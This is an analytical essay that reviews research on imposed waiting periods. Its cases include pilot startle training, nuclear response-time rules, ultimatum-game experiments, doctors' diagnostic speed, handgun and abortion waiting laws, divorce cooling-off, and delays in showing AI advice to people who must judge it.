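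| | Pilots with COOL | Pilots without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate handling | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The differences in handling and decisions were statistically significant. The diagnosis scores were equal because, in each scenario, the same number of pilots in each group succeeded. For example, seven of the twelve pilots in each group identified the flap problem, and nobody worked out that the cargo had moved.

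The trained pilots nevertheless made better decisions afterwards. More of them flew a longer final approach when the airspeed reading was wrong, and more avoided extending the flaps further after one had failed. Such choices add a margin of safety even when the pilot doesn't know the cause. The routine seems to have helped pilots cope with a problem they understood no better than the others did. Similarly, an employee who can't tell whether a payment is fraudulent may be able to choose a less risky next step.

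The drawback of the training appeared in the first seconds. When the flap failed, all twelve untrained pilots kept the aircraft from banking more than 40 degrees, compared with eight of the trained ones. When the cargo slid back, the nose pitched up violently, and ten trained pilots let it rise too far. Of the eight with usable recordings, five began calling out their instruments before they had brought the nose back down, although they had explicit instructions to fly the aircraft first.

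The pilots also had to read their instruments aloud and state a plan, so the trial does not show that time by itself improved the later decisions. They had also just practised the routine and knew that the researchers wanted to test it. Fading alarm does not look like a good explanation either, because the trained pilots rated their anxiety somewhat higher on average than the others did, although that difference could have been due to chance.

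Some pilots found COOL too much work. *Easy as ABC* describes a shorter successor, Aviate-Breathe-Check, which puts flying the aircraft first. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* reports that the new routine had no significant effect on flying performance, stress or mental effort among 25 airline pilots. A trial that small could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

Pilots also have to remember to use such a routine. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (2019), Landman, Groen and colleagues studied a routine in which a pilot slowly turns his head from the side window, across the instruments, to face his colleague. After watching a video about it, 38 airline pilots flew a training scenario. Only 18% used it, and many thought it hard to apply. The low uptake fits Elster's observation that people rarely impose delays on themselves.

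Training can also reduce the need for a pause. Landman had ten pilots practise in varied and unpredictable conditions, while another ten always knew what was coming. In a new situation, the first group was more likely to apply what it had practised and landed successfully more often. These pilots had practised revising their understanding of a situation, a skill that breathing exercises can't teach.

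### Thirty minutes without the operators

Nuclear engineers design plants to reduce the need for quick thinking. Under the industry's *30-minute rule*, automatic systems should be able to keep a plant safe for the first half-hour after an accident begins, even if the operators do nothing. These systems shut down the reactor and keep it cool while the operators find out what has happened.

The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), applies similar reasoning to individual actions. It sets criteria for the minimum time designers should allow for operators to respond to a *design basis event*, an accident that the plant must be able to withstand. The criteria determine whether designers may leave an action to the operators or have to automate it or redesign the system.

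Suppose, using invented figures, that a pump has to start within five minutes of a pipe breaking, and the criteria allow operators at least ten minutes to recognise the break and respond. The designers can't count on the operators, so the pump must start automatically. If a tank needs refilling two hours later, they can leave that to a person.

The next edition, ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), specifies the time requirements that an action must meet before analysts can *credit* it, or assume in the safety analysis that operators will perform it in time. The current version, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track those requirements. Designers therefore have to justify their assumptions about how quickly people will respond.

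The 30-minute rule removes the need for operators to decide quickly, but it doesn't forbid them to act in the first half-hour, so it isn't a gap in the sense used so far. An operator who misunderstands the situation could still make things worse in the first minute. A locked button would stop the operator from acting, but it would do nothing to keep the plant safe. A bank's hold prevents immediate action and also provides protection, because delaying the decision keeps the money in place.

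When diagnosing a fault and keeping the system stable are separate jobs, a short pause can help with diagnosis only if something keeps the system stable in the meantime, and keeps working despite the fault that caused the surprise. The autopilot would normally have kept flight 447 steady while the crew looked for a problem, but its disconnection was what surprised them. One co-pilot then had to keep the aircraft steady himself while the other searched for the cause. This was a sensible division of work, and they followed it at first, but it failed because the co-pilot who was flying was as confused as his colleague.

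## Do people decide differently after an imposed wait?

The pilots who learned COOL did more than wait. Experiments in economics and psychology come closer to testing the effect of waiting alone. Researchers make some people wait before deciding, let others decide at once, and compare their choices. Some found large differences and others found none.

### Less work now or more work later

In the scheduling experiment described earlier, Imas and colleagues gave 122 online workers the tedious job of counting the zeros in tables of 150 digits, which took about a minute per table. In one of the choices, a worker could do 40 tables in the first hour, 60 in the second, or a mixture, for the same $20. Workers who chose at once put everything in the first hour in 46% of their choices, compared with 73% among those who read the terms and then waited an hour before choosing.

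Two other choices suggest that the wait helped people see which option involved less work, rather than simply making them keener to get a chore over with. When postponing added no extra tables, the wait had a smaller effect. When postponing cut the work from 40 tables to 35, those who had waited were somewhat more likely to postpone. Both of these effects could have been due to chance.

The laboratory version had 72 participants, and waiting increased the work they assigned to the earlier period by 14%, slightly less than online.

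Imas and colleagues then tried a longer wait with 258 customers of a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Each customer received a coupon for cassava flour, a staple food there. Some could exchange it that day for one bag, the next day for two, and so on up to five. The others had the same schedule, but it started a day later. At the first opportunity, 25% of the customers who could redeem at once took the single bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait.

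The shop experiment is less controlled than the other two. Customers without the wait were already in the shop, so taking the flour immediately saved them a trip. They may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later, whereas everyone in the other group had to come back and trust it either way. Most customers visited the shop every day, and the effect did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for distance from the shop and trust in other people, but the researchers still don't rule these explanations out.

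Customers who had to wait also took home no more flour on average than the others, and probably slightly less. This follows from the 25% and 9% combined with the finding that, among customers who passed up the single bag, those without the imposed wait held out 0.73 days longer on average. More of those without the wait held out for the full five bags, while most of those with it settled for four. Both amounts became available on the fourth day after a customer received the coupon, so some people may have been willing to wait a certain number of days, whatever the reward. The imposed day prevented the hastiest choice but seems to have used up some of the time people were willing to wait.

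### Unfair offers

Two experiments used the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or reject the division. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Responders often reject very unequal offers, although this costs them money.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students at Maastricht University play for €10. Half played a version in which the responder replied to the offer straight away. In the other version, the responder spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire after seeing the offer and then replied. The acceptance rate for €1 offers was 0% without the delay and 66% with it, and for €2 offers it was 16% without the delay and 75% with it. In the article they published the following year, they summarise the change as a rise from under 20% to between 60% and 80%.

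This is a very large effect, but it comes from few people. Each version had 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer. The proposers also knew whether there would be a delay, and they made somewhat lower offers when there was one.

What people did during the ten minutes didn't seem to matter. Some answered questions about things like their favourite colour, some solved problems like those in intelligence tests, and some gave opinions on social justice. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the three questionnaires, although the groups were too small to reveal modest differences. The result fits the idea that anger fades even when people are busy with something else, but the students may also have thought about the offer while answering.

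A 24-hour wait had much less effect in an internet experiment with 1,250 participants. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) let proposers offer either an equal split of ten units or a split of eight for themselves and two for the responder. Responders answered at once, then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later and that the proposer would see only the final one. Each unit was worth €1 in cash in one version of the experiment. In the other, it was a lottery ticket with the same expected value and a small chance of winning €500, meant to make the stakes feel higher.

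The table shows what happened to the unequal offers.

| | Lottery tickets | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Responders who received an unequal offer | 112 | 94 |
| Rejected it at first | 31 (27.7%) | 40 (42.6%) |
| Switched from rejecting to accepting | 11 | 9 |
| Switched from accepting to rejecting | 3 | 6 |
| Rejected it after 24 hours | 23 (20.5%) | 37 (39.4%) |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people consider the stakes high, but their counts support this only weakly. About as many people changed their minds over cash as over lottery tickets, but more of the changes over cash cancelled each other out. Rejections fell by seven percentage points with lottery tickets and three with cash, and so few people switched that this difference could easily be due to chance. Even the fall with lottery tickets is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts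 only results in the predicted direction. A two-sided test of the same data gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

No one got a chance to reconsider immediately, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the 24 hours from the effect of being asked twice. But the participants' explanations suggest that some had calmed down. One wrote that the first rejection came from a "desire to pay player A back" and that reason had prevailed. Most of those who switched to accepting lottery tickets gave a simpler reason, that two tickets were better than none.

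The two experiments differ in more than the length of the wait. The Maastricht students had not replied when their wait began, whereas the internet participants had already answered and would have had to reverse that answer to decide differently. More than half of the internet participants also took the €2 at once, compared with 16% in Maastricht, so their acceptance rate had less room to rise.

### Sharing, cheating and making rules for others

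Having an extra day to decide affected neither generosity nor honesty in a study by Andersen, Gneezy and colleagues (*Allowing for Reflection Time does not Change Behavior*). They compared people who had the extra day with people who chose immediately. Some played a *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to share a sum and the recipient has no say. Others played a game in which they could gain by cheating.

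People can change what they respond to even when their average choice stays the same. In a laboratory experiment, Kessler, Kivimaki and Niederle tracked the same people's choices over one minute in ten dictator games and ten prisoner's dilemmas. As the minute passed, participants paid more attention to how much good their generosity would do. Suppose giving up $1 gives the recipient $3 in one game and 50 cents in another. A person who thinks it over may give more in the first game and less in the second, leaving her total unchanged.

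Grossmann's experiment with the 25 boxes also found no effect, but there the players might have to wait, not the rule-makers who set their limits. The 2,702 rule-makers set limits that averaged about 17 or 18 boxes whether or not players had to wait, and the data rule out a difference larger than about one and a half boxes. The rule-makers expected waiting to make players more cautious by about one box, but they apparently didn't consider that a reason to give players more freedom.

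Only four people played the box game, one in each version, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether having to wait changes people's decisions. It does provide a good deal of evidence about how rule-makers see waiting periods.

### When a different decision is a better one

A responder who accepts €2 after a ten-minute wait gains €2, but she gives up her protest and lets a proposer who treated her unfairly keep €8. If she cares about punishing unfairness, it would have been reasonable to give up the €2 and reject the offer. Grimm and Mengel ask whether the immediate or the delayed decision reveals a person's true preferences, but their data can't show which.

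People can underestimate a grievance when calm just as easily as they can exaggerate it when angry, so the later decision is not necessarily more reliable. Delay can also benefit whoever caused the anger. Grimm and Mengel mention that public administrations often announce bad news on a Friday afternoon, when nobody can react until Monday. If the complaints are milder on Monday, the administration benefits, but the public may have given up a justified objection.

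The box game has the same difficulty, even though it involves only money and probability. Opening 12 or 13 boxes gives the highest average winnings, $124.80. A player who opens only eight after a day's thought will win less on average but is less likely to win nothing. Whether she has improved her decision depends on how much she dislikes risk.

Delay can change a choice even when it gives the person no reason to change it. *Delay, Doubt, and Decision* reports two experiments in which people who were led to put off a decision became less likely to pick the option that people normally choose. A further experiment supported the explanation that they took their own delay as a sign of doubt and attached the doubt to the most prominent option. An employee who asks for another hour might become suspicious of a payment just because she asked. She has less reason to become suspicious when the bank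 imposes the hour on everyone.

The employee's decision has a right answer, at least in principle, because the payment is either fraudulent or genuine. The experiments with unfair offers show that a wait can change what people decide, but to test whether it would make her more accurate, researchers need tasks with answers they can mark right or wrong.

### Doctors who slow down

Several trials have tested whether doctors diagnose better when they take more time. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 written cases to doctors in their second year of specialist training. They told 96 of them to work as quickly as possible without making mistakes, and 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group averaged 89 seconds per case and the fast group 69. The careful doctors got 45.0% of the diagnoses right and the fast ones 44.5%, a difference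 that chance could easily explain.

The fast doctors took part in 2010 and the careful ones in 2011, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, removed that problem by randomly assigning doctors to fast or slow instructions. They tested 152 doctors in training and 46 experienced emergency physicians, again with 20 written cases. The slow instructions added 18 seconds per case and made no difference to accuracy. The experienced physicians were right 71% of the time, compared with 43% for the trainees, and were also quicker.

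*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which a slow-down strategy also did not improve the accuracy of trainees and senior doctors. The trial used cases designed to mislead, with a tempting but wrong first answer, where one might expect slowing down to help.

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 117 trainee doctors spent an average of 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 seconds on wrong ones. Since hard cases take longer, these figures don't show what would happen if the doctors had to wait.

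None of these trials imposed a wait. The "slow" doctors took about 20 seconds longer, which is much less than ten minutes or a day. They also worked from written cases, so taking longer couldn't give them new information, such as a blood test result or a colleague's opinion, as it might in a hospital. The trials therefore give good evidence against telling doctors to be more careful, but weaker evidence against longer delays.

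Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, offers an explanation for the disappointing results. He argues that errors come from not having the right knowledge available, and that both fast and slow reasoning produce them. A trainee who has never learned to recognise a rare disease won't recognise it if given another 20 seconds. In the drift-diffusion model, her drift is close to zero because she can't interpret the evidence in the case.

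### Where waiting improved judgement

People became more accurate after an imposed wait in a task that required no special knowledge. In *Pause before action*, Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2025) asked 123 people in Japan to judge whether black squares made up more than half of a grid. The answer options appeared immediately for some participants and after either one second or two and a half seconds for others. Both pauses improved accuracy, but the longer one irritated people more. The grid contained everything participants needed, so a little more time could help them judge it.

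The other positive result involves memory. Allie Sinclair and her colleagues at Duke University ran nine online studies with 569 participants in total, described in Neuroscience News' *"Sleeping on It" Helps With Rational Decision Making*. People looked through boxes of goods for an imaginary garage sale, one item at a time, and earned money according to the boxes they chose. Each box held 20 items with the same total value, but in some the valuable items came first.

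People who judged the boxes straight away preferred those with the best items at the top and overestimated their value by about 10%. Those who judged the next day did not favour a strong start over a strong middle or end. They did not earn more, because the boxes were all worth the same, but favouring a strong start would have lost people money if the boxes had differed in value.

Sinclair and her colleagues also found that judging the boxes soon after seeing them led to a lasting preference for a strong start. A night's delay after a first judgement evidently did not undo that preference.

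### What separates the positive results from the null ones

The length of the wait doesn't explain which decisions changed. A one-second wait improved judgements of a grid and a ten-minute wait greatly changed replies to unfair offers, but a one-day wait did not change sharing or cheating.

A better explanation is that waiting matters when the first reaction conflicts with something the person will care about more later. The online workers wanted a free hour now but also less work, and the Maastricht students were probably angry but also wanted the money. People deciding whether to share money or cheat face a conflict too, but they have faced it many times before and may have settled it long before the experiment. This explanation came after the results, and the experiments differ in many other ways, so it needs a direct test.

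The evidence is better on what people need to know before the wait begins. The hour's wait made a difference to the online workers only if they had already seen the terms. The doctors also had the case in front of them, but the facts were of little use to those who lacked the knowledge to interpret them. A bank employee who overlooked a changed account number because she was rushing might notice it if she had more time with the file, but one who doesn't know that fraudsters pose as solicitors needs training.

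The effect of a wait probably also depends on whether the person has already answered. Sinclair's studies suggest this, as does the contrast between the two ultimatum experiments, although those differed in other respects. This is a reason to keep the employee's buttons locked until two o'clock rather than let her approve the payment at ten and reconsider before four.

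## What have legal waiting periods achieved?

The laboratory experiments mostly involved small sums and short waits. Governments have imposed waits of days or months on much larger decisions. They did so only in some places and years, so researchers can compare the results. The most extensive evidence comes from American laws that make people wait before they collect a gun.

### Waiting for a handgun

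Handgun waiting periods typically put two to seven days between buying a handgun and receiving it. Supporters hope that rage or a suicidal crisis will pass before the buyer has the weapon.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in handgun waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. They used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which here compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopt a law with the change elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose gun homicides fall by 25% in states that adopt a wait and by 10% in the others over the same years. The adopting states then have 75% of their earlier rate and the others 90%. Dividing 0.75 by 0.90 gives 0.83, so the estimated effect of the law is a 17% reduction.

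The full calculation does this for all states and years at once:

log(death rate) = state + year + β × waiting period + γ × background check + other factors

The state term accounts for permanent differences in violence between states, and the year term accounts for national rises and falls. The other factors include poverty, income and alcohol consumption. After these adjustments, β is the estimated effect of the wait.

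Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state, and 7–11% fewer gun suicides. The suicide result was less secure because, unlike the homicide result, it did not hold up when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend. If suicides were already falling faster in the states that later adopted a wait, the difference would be wrongly attributed to the law.

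They also looked at a change that most of the affected states had not chosen. From February 1994 to November 1998, a federal law, the Brady Act, required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers and a five-day wait to allow time for the checks. Nineteen states had a waiting period only because of this law, so a state's own response to its crime figures is a less likely explanation for any change in gun deaths. The estimates for these years were 17% fewer gun homicides and 6% fewer gun suicides. These are close to the long-run figures but not independent of them, because the longer period includes the Brady years.

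The Brady wait gave local police time to investigate the buyer and gave the buyer time to calm down. Some states had instant background checks and no wait, so the researchers could estimate the effects of the two policies separately. But police with five days may check more thoroughly than a computer does in a few minutes, so part of the benefit credited to waiting could come from better information about the buyer.

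### What later studies found

Other researchers have not consistently found the effect on homicide. The economist Griffin Edwards and colleagues examined changes in state law from 1990 to 2013 and found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2–5% but did not prevent homicides (reported in Medical Xpress, 2018).

In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) found even smaller effects. They modelled yearly changes in death rates over the first five years after a law took effect, and estimated the effects of ten gun policies together because states often adopt several at once. Their best estimate for waiting periods was a 2% fall in gun suicides and a 1% fall in gun homicides. The 95% range for homicides ran from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes the 17% fall that Luca and colleagues reported.

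Schell and colleagues assumed from the start that a single gun law is unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20% in either direction, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. They estimated a 5% fall in all gun deaths, but falls of only 2% or less in suicides and in homicides, which together make up nearly all of those deaths. The researchers modelled each outcome separately, and the mismatch is a sign of how imprecise the estimates are.

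The evidence on suicide is more consistent. Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, used county records from 1991 to 2019 and found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall under waiting periods. The reduction came from counties more than 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. They found no statistically significant reduction in counties closer to such a state. We would expect this if the delay itself prevents deaths and people near a border can avoid it.

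*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) gives the largest recent estimate. It used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that gun suicides fell by 12% after states adopted a waiting period. Longer waits went with larger falls, which supports the idea that time matters.

Several of their other results are hard to explain. When states repealed their waits, gun suicides rose by 4.5%, but suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. A law about guns should mainly affect gun deaths, so something else was probably changing in those states. The reported fall of 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people, or 12%, implies a starting rate of about 8 for the whole population, while the fall of 14.4 for white people, or 37%, implies a starting rate of about 39. White people were a large majority of Americans for most of those years, so the two rates can't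 both be right if Hadah and colleagues calculated them in the same way. They also found the largest effects among people over 55, whereas a study they cite by Donohue, Cai and Ravi found them among younger people.

| Study | Years | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | 7–11% fewer | 17% fewer with guns |
| Edwards, in Medical Xpress | 1990–2013 | 2–5% fewer | No reduction |
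| Schell and colleagues | 1981–2019 | 2% fewer, very uncertain | 1% fewer with guns, very uncertain |
| Arnold and Priestley | 1991–2019 | 5% fewer | – |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | 12% fewer | – |

The main review of this research is the fifth edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, from the research organisation RAND (2026), where Schell and colleagues also work. It covers 207 studies of 18 types of law. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. Moderate is below the top rating, "supportive". The ratings measure only the strength of the evidence, so a small effect could earn a high rating. Even so, the stronger evidence for total homicides than for gun homicides is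 strange, since a gun law would presumably work by preventing gun homicides.

The safest conclusion seems to be that waiting periods modestly reduce gun suicides, perhaps by around 5%, with a real possibility that they also prevent some homicides. Even 5% would be a large benefit from a few days' delay. Suicide attempts with a gun are far more likely to be fatal than those by most other methods, so a person who gets through the crisis without a gun has a much better chance of surviving. Waiting periods can do little for people who already have a gun at home, which limits the possible size of the effect.

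### Could the wait leave someone defenceless?

Opponents of waiting periods object that a person under threat may need a gun immediately. In response, the campaign group Giffords cites an analysis of nearly a million first-time buyers in California, which found no homicides among the buyers or the people they lived with during the ten-day wait.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at a homicide rate of 5 per 100,000 people a year, a million people would have only one or two homicides in ten days, and a few more if we count the people they live with. Given the result, a large number of deaths during the wait is very unlikely, but the result doesn't cover assaults that the victims survived or show whether a gun would have protected anybody.

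The legal position is unsettled. *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period* (Newsradio WGAN, 2026) reports that the court refused in October 2026 to hear gun-rights groups' challenge to Maine's law. *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (Cam Edwards, 2026), published on a gun-rights website, reports that a federal court halted New Mexico's seven-day wait a month later. If that wait stays suspended, researchers will have another change in the law to study.

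### Three days in Utah

In May 2012 Utah became the first American state where a 72-hour waiting period for abortion took effect. A woman had to attend an information visit in person and return at least three days later for the procedure.

Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016), in *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, with other colleagues, recruited 500 women at information visits to four clinics. The women answered questions before they heard the information that the state requires, and researchers telephoned them three weeks later. They reached 309 women, of whom:

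- 267 (86%) had had an abortion
- 25 (8%) were no longer seeking one
- 8 (3%) had miscarried or discovered that they had not been pregnant
- 7 (2%) were still seeking one
- 1 was undecided
- 1 had passed her clinic's limit on how far into a pregnancy it would perform an abortion, because of the wait.

Most of the women had made up their minds before the first visit. They averaged 15 on a scale of conflict about the decision from 0 to 100, where scores below 25 are usually associated with carrying out a decision. Among them, 70% preferred an abortion and felt no conflict, 25% preferred one but felt some conflict, and 5% preferred to have the baby.

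These first answers predicted much of what happened. Of the 27 women who had stopped seeking an abortion, were undecided or had passed the limit, 11 had at first preferred to have the baby, nine had preferred an abortion but felt conflicted, and only seven had preferred an abortion and felt sure. A woman who scored 20 points higher on the conflict scale had about three times the odds of still being pregnant three weeks later.

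The study can't show how many women the wait itself influenced, because it had no comparison group without a 72-hour wait. Some women might have changed their minds because of the information, and a few said other people had supported them. The 37% of participants whom the researchers couldn't reach might also have decided differently from the rest.

Roberts and colleagues cite earlier research that found 24-hour waits did not affect abortion rates. Rules that required two visits did seem to reduce the number of women having abortions, and to increase the number who travelled to another state or had the procedure in the second trimester. A second trip costs money and requires time off work, so a fall in abortions after such a law is not good evidence that women used the delay to reconsider.

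### What the wait cost

In practice, the three-day wait lasted eight days on average, most often because the clinic had no earlier appointment. The extra visit cost women an average of $44, and their household income averaged about $22,000 a year. To arrange the visit, 6% had to reveal that they were seeking an abortion to someone who would not otherwise have known.

When asked about the hardest part of waiting, 22% of the women said they wanted the abortion to be over, and 11% mentioned the advancing pregnancy. Some feared they would become too far along to use medication and need a surgical procedure. Another 8% said the wait made them question their decision. Having several more days to worry can make a woman question even a sound decision, though supporters of the law might count such doubts as a success.

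Supporters want to give women time to reconsider before a step they can't reverse. KQED quotes Steve Eliason, the state representative who sponsored the law, responding to the study: "Even if it's effective for a handful of people, what's the rush?" He said nobody had expected every woman to change her mind.

Eliason is right that a small share of changed decisions can matter, and people who regard abortion as a grave wrong will give each one great weight. But the burdens of waiting are part of the answer to his question about the rush. Roberts and colleagues add that clinics commonly encourage conflicted women to take more time, without a law that delays everybody. If Utah had imposed the wait only on women who felt conflicted or preferred to have the baby, it would still have covered 20 of the 27. The conflict score would then have worked much like a flag, and most women would have avoided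 the delay.

### Purchases and divorces

A right to cancel a purchase imposes none of these burdens in advance, since the buyer gets the goods immediately. She can also try them, and may learn something that a three-day wait would not have taught her.

The buyer has to act to cancel a purchase. If she has second thoughts about a vacuum cleaner, she must know that she can cancel, remember the deadline, admit to herself that she made a mistake and send the notice. These difficulties may help explain why some of the customers Harrison describes responded only when the seller contacted them.

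The right to cancel may still be useful even if buyers rarely use it. Most buyers may be content with what they bought, and a salesman who knows that his customers can cancel may put less pressure on them. Counting cancellations would miss that benefit, so researchers would have to compare sales with and without the right to measure it.

In divorce law, much can depend on the *default on expiry*, which is what happens if nobody acts before the wait ends. Since January 2021, China's Civil Code has required couples who agree to divorce to wait 30 days before the divorce takes effect, which officials call a cooling-off period. Either spouse can withdraw the application during that time. The couple then have another 30 days to collect the divorce certificate together, or the application lapses. South Korea makes couples who agree to divorce wait one month, or three if they have children.

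Divorces could fall after such a law because couples reconciled, or because they postponed the divorce, missed the second appointment or went to court, where the 30-day rule doesn't apply. When one spouse withdraws, the other may still want the divorce. To find out whether the wait prevented hasty decisions, researchers would need to follow the couples for several years and interview both spouses.

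### Comparing the four kinds of decision

| | Was the impulse short-lived? | Had the person already deliberated? | Could the act be undone? | Did the wait do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Handgun** | Often, for someone in a crisis | Less likely in a crisis | The purchase could, a death could not | Possibly, for someone under threat |
| **Abortion** | Rarely, judging by the Utah study | Usually | No | Yes: money, privacy, distress and a later procedure |
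| **Doorstep purchase** | Often, under sales pressure | Often not | Usually, by cancelling | Little, since the buyer already has the goods |
| **Divorce by agreement** | Sometimes, after a quarrel | Often, but perhaps only one spouse | Only by remarrying | Possibly serious in a violent marriage |

The delays in the first two rows are similar in length and both precede something irreversible, but the case for waiting is much stronger for guns, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify a delay. The gun laws probably save lives because some buyers are in a state that will pass, and most other buyers lose only a few days. In Utah, the wait was supposed to encourage women to think about their decision, but most had already done so, and the delay could make the procedure harder.

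The entries for purchases and divorces describe typical cases, and they are based more on the nature of those decisions than on measured results. A man who buys a hunting rifle after months of research has deliberated as much as anyone in Utah, but he is hard to distinguish legally from a buyer in a crisis, so both have to wait.

### How far the laws resemble an approver's decision

In all four cases, the law gives the extra time mainly to the person who wants the action, either to reconsider beforehand or, with purchases, to cancel afterwards. That person is more like the customer who ordered the £40,000 payment than the employee who reviews it. The evidence from gun laws therefore gives some reason to hope that a hold will help a frightened or deceived customer. It is much less relevant to an employee who has no strong feelings about the payment and is inclined to release it from habit.

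The Brady Act comes closest to the employee's position, because it gave local police five days to check whether a stranger buying a gun had a criminal record or was otherwise legally barred from owning one. The studies count statewide deaths rather than individual officers' decisions, so they can't show whether officers made fewer mistakes when they had more time.

An approver also doesn't bear most of the harm from waiting. The women in Utah knew exactly how the extra week was hurting them, but the bank employee is mostly unaffected if the customer doesn't get her flat, so a delay may look to the employee like the safe choice.

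## Does waiting help people judge advice from an AI?

Unlike the gun buyers and the women in Utah, the bank employee has a recommendation from a machine. She could accept the advice when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or reject it when it is right (*under-reliance*). If the £40,000 payment is fraudulent and the software labels it genuine, an over-reliant employee releases the money.

Researchers who test delays mostly hope to reduce over-reliance. An employee who ignored the software would never over-rely on it, but she would also lose all the help it could give her. Reducing over-reliance is therefore an improvement only if people don't lose as much by rejecting good advice.

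### Making people wait for the advice

In 2019, Joon Sung Park and colleagues published an experiment called *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, cite it as evidence that a delay can help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and that people may consider slow advice more accurate because they take the delay as a sign of deliberation. The first effect would help the bank employee whether or not the software was right, but the second would make her more likely to accept its mistakes.

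The 30-second wait in *To Trust or to Think* drew on that experiment. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. In each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and swap it for one with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something that contained few.

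The wait was one of three forcing functions. Another made participants answer before they saw the advice, and the third hid the advice until they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using the forcing functions. The table shows how often each group found the right ingredient.

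| | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Immediate advice | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Forcing functions | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

The paper reports the first and last columns. The middle column is an approximation calculated from them, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

The forcing functions helped people resist bad advice, but they seem to have made people reject some good advice too, so overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, people did better with no AI than with any of the forcing functions.

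If people kept responding to good and bad advice at these rates, the same forcing functions would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. This threshold is rough because it depends on a five-point difference that could be due to chance, but a modern system may be right far more than 80% of the time.

A bank might still accept the loss of accuracy. In the invented example from earlier, releasing a fraudulent payment costs £40,000 and refusing a genuine one costs £6,000, so the bank could wrongly refuse six genuine payments for each extra fraud it stopped and still save money.

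It is unclear how much the wait itself contributed. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, but only about 44 people used each design, and each saw just three wrong recommendations. A test that small could easily miss a real difference between waiting 30 seconds and having to give an answer.

The benefit also depended on how much participants enjoy demanding mental work. Among those who enjoy it more, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The first group, despite its clearer gains, trusted and liked the forcing functions less than the ordinary designs.

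### Twenty minutes without the chatbot

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested a much longer wait, on a task more like an approver's. The 393 participants played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and had to write an essay defending their decision to accept or refuse the offer.

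A chatbot that had access to all the documents was available for the first third of the time, for the final third, throughout, or not at all. Some participants had ten minutes in total and others had 30. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on whether a source could be trusted, and lost points for inventions and repetition. The average scores were:

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes in total | 30 minutes in total |
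|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People with only ten minutes did significantly worse if they had to wait for the chatbot than if they had it from the start. Those who waited got the chatbot with just over three minutes left, and 38% of them couldn't use it effectively.

When people had 30 minutes, the order reversed. The most useful comparison for judging a delay is between people who had the chatbot throughout and people who worked alone for the first 20 minutes. Those who waited scored about one point higher, but chance could explain that difference and all the others in the 30-minute column. There is much stronger evidence that the best time to provide the chatbot depends on how long people have.

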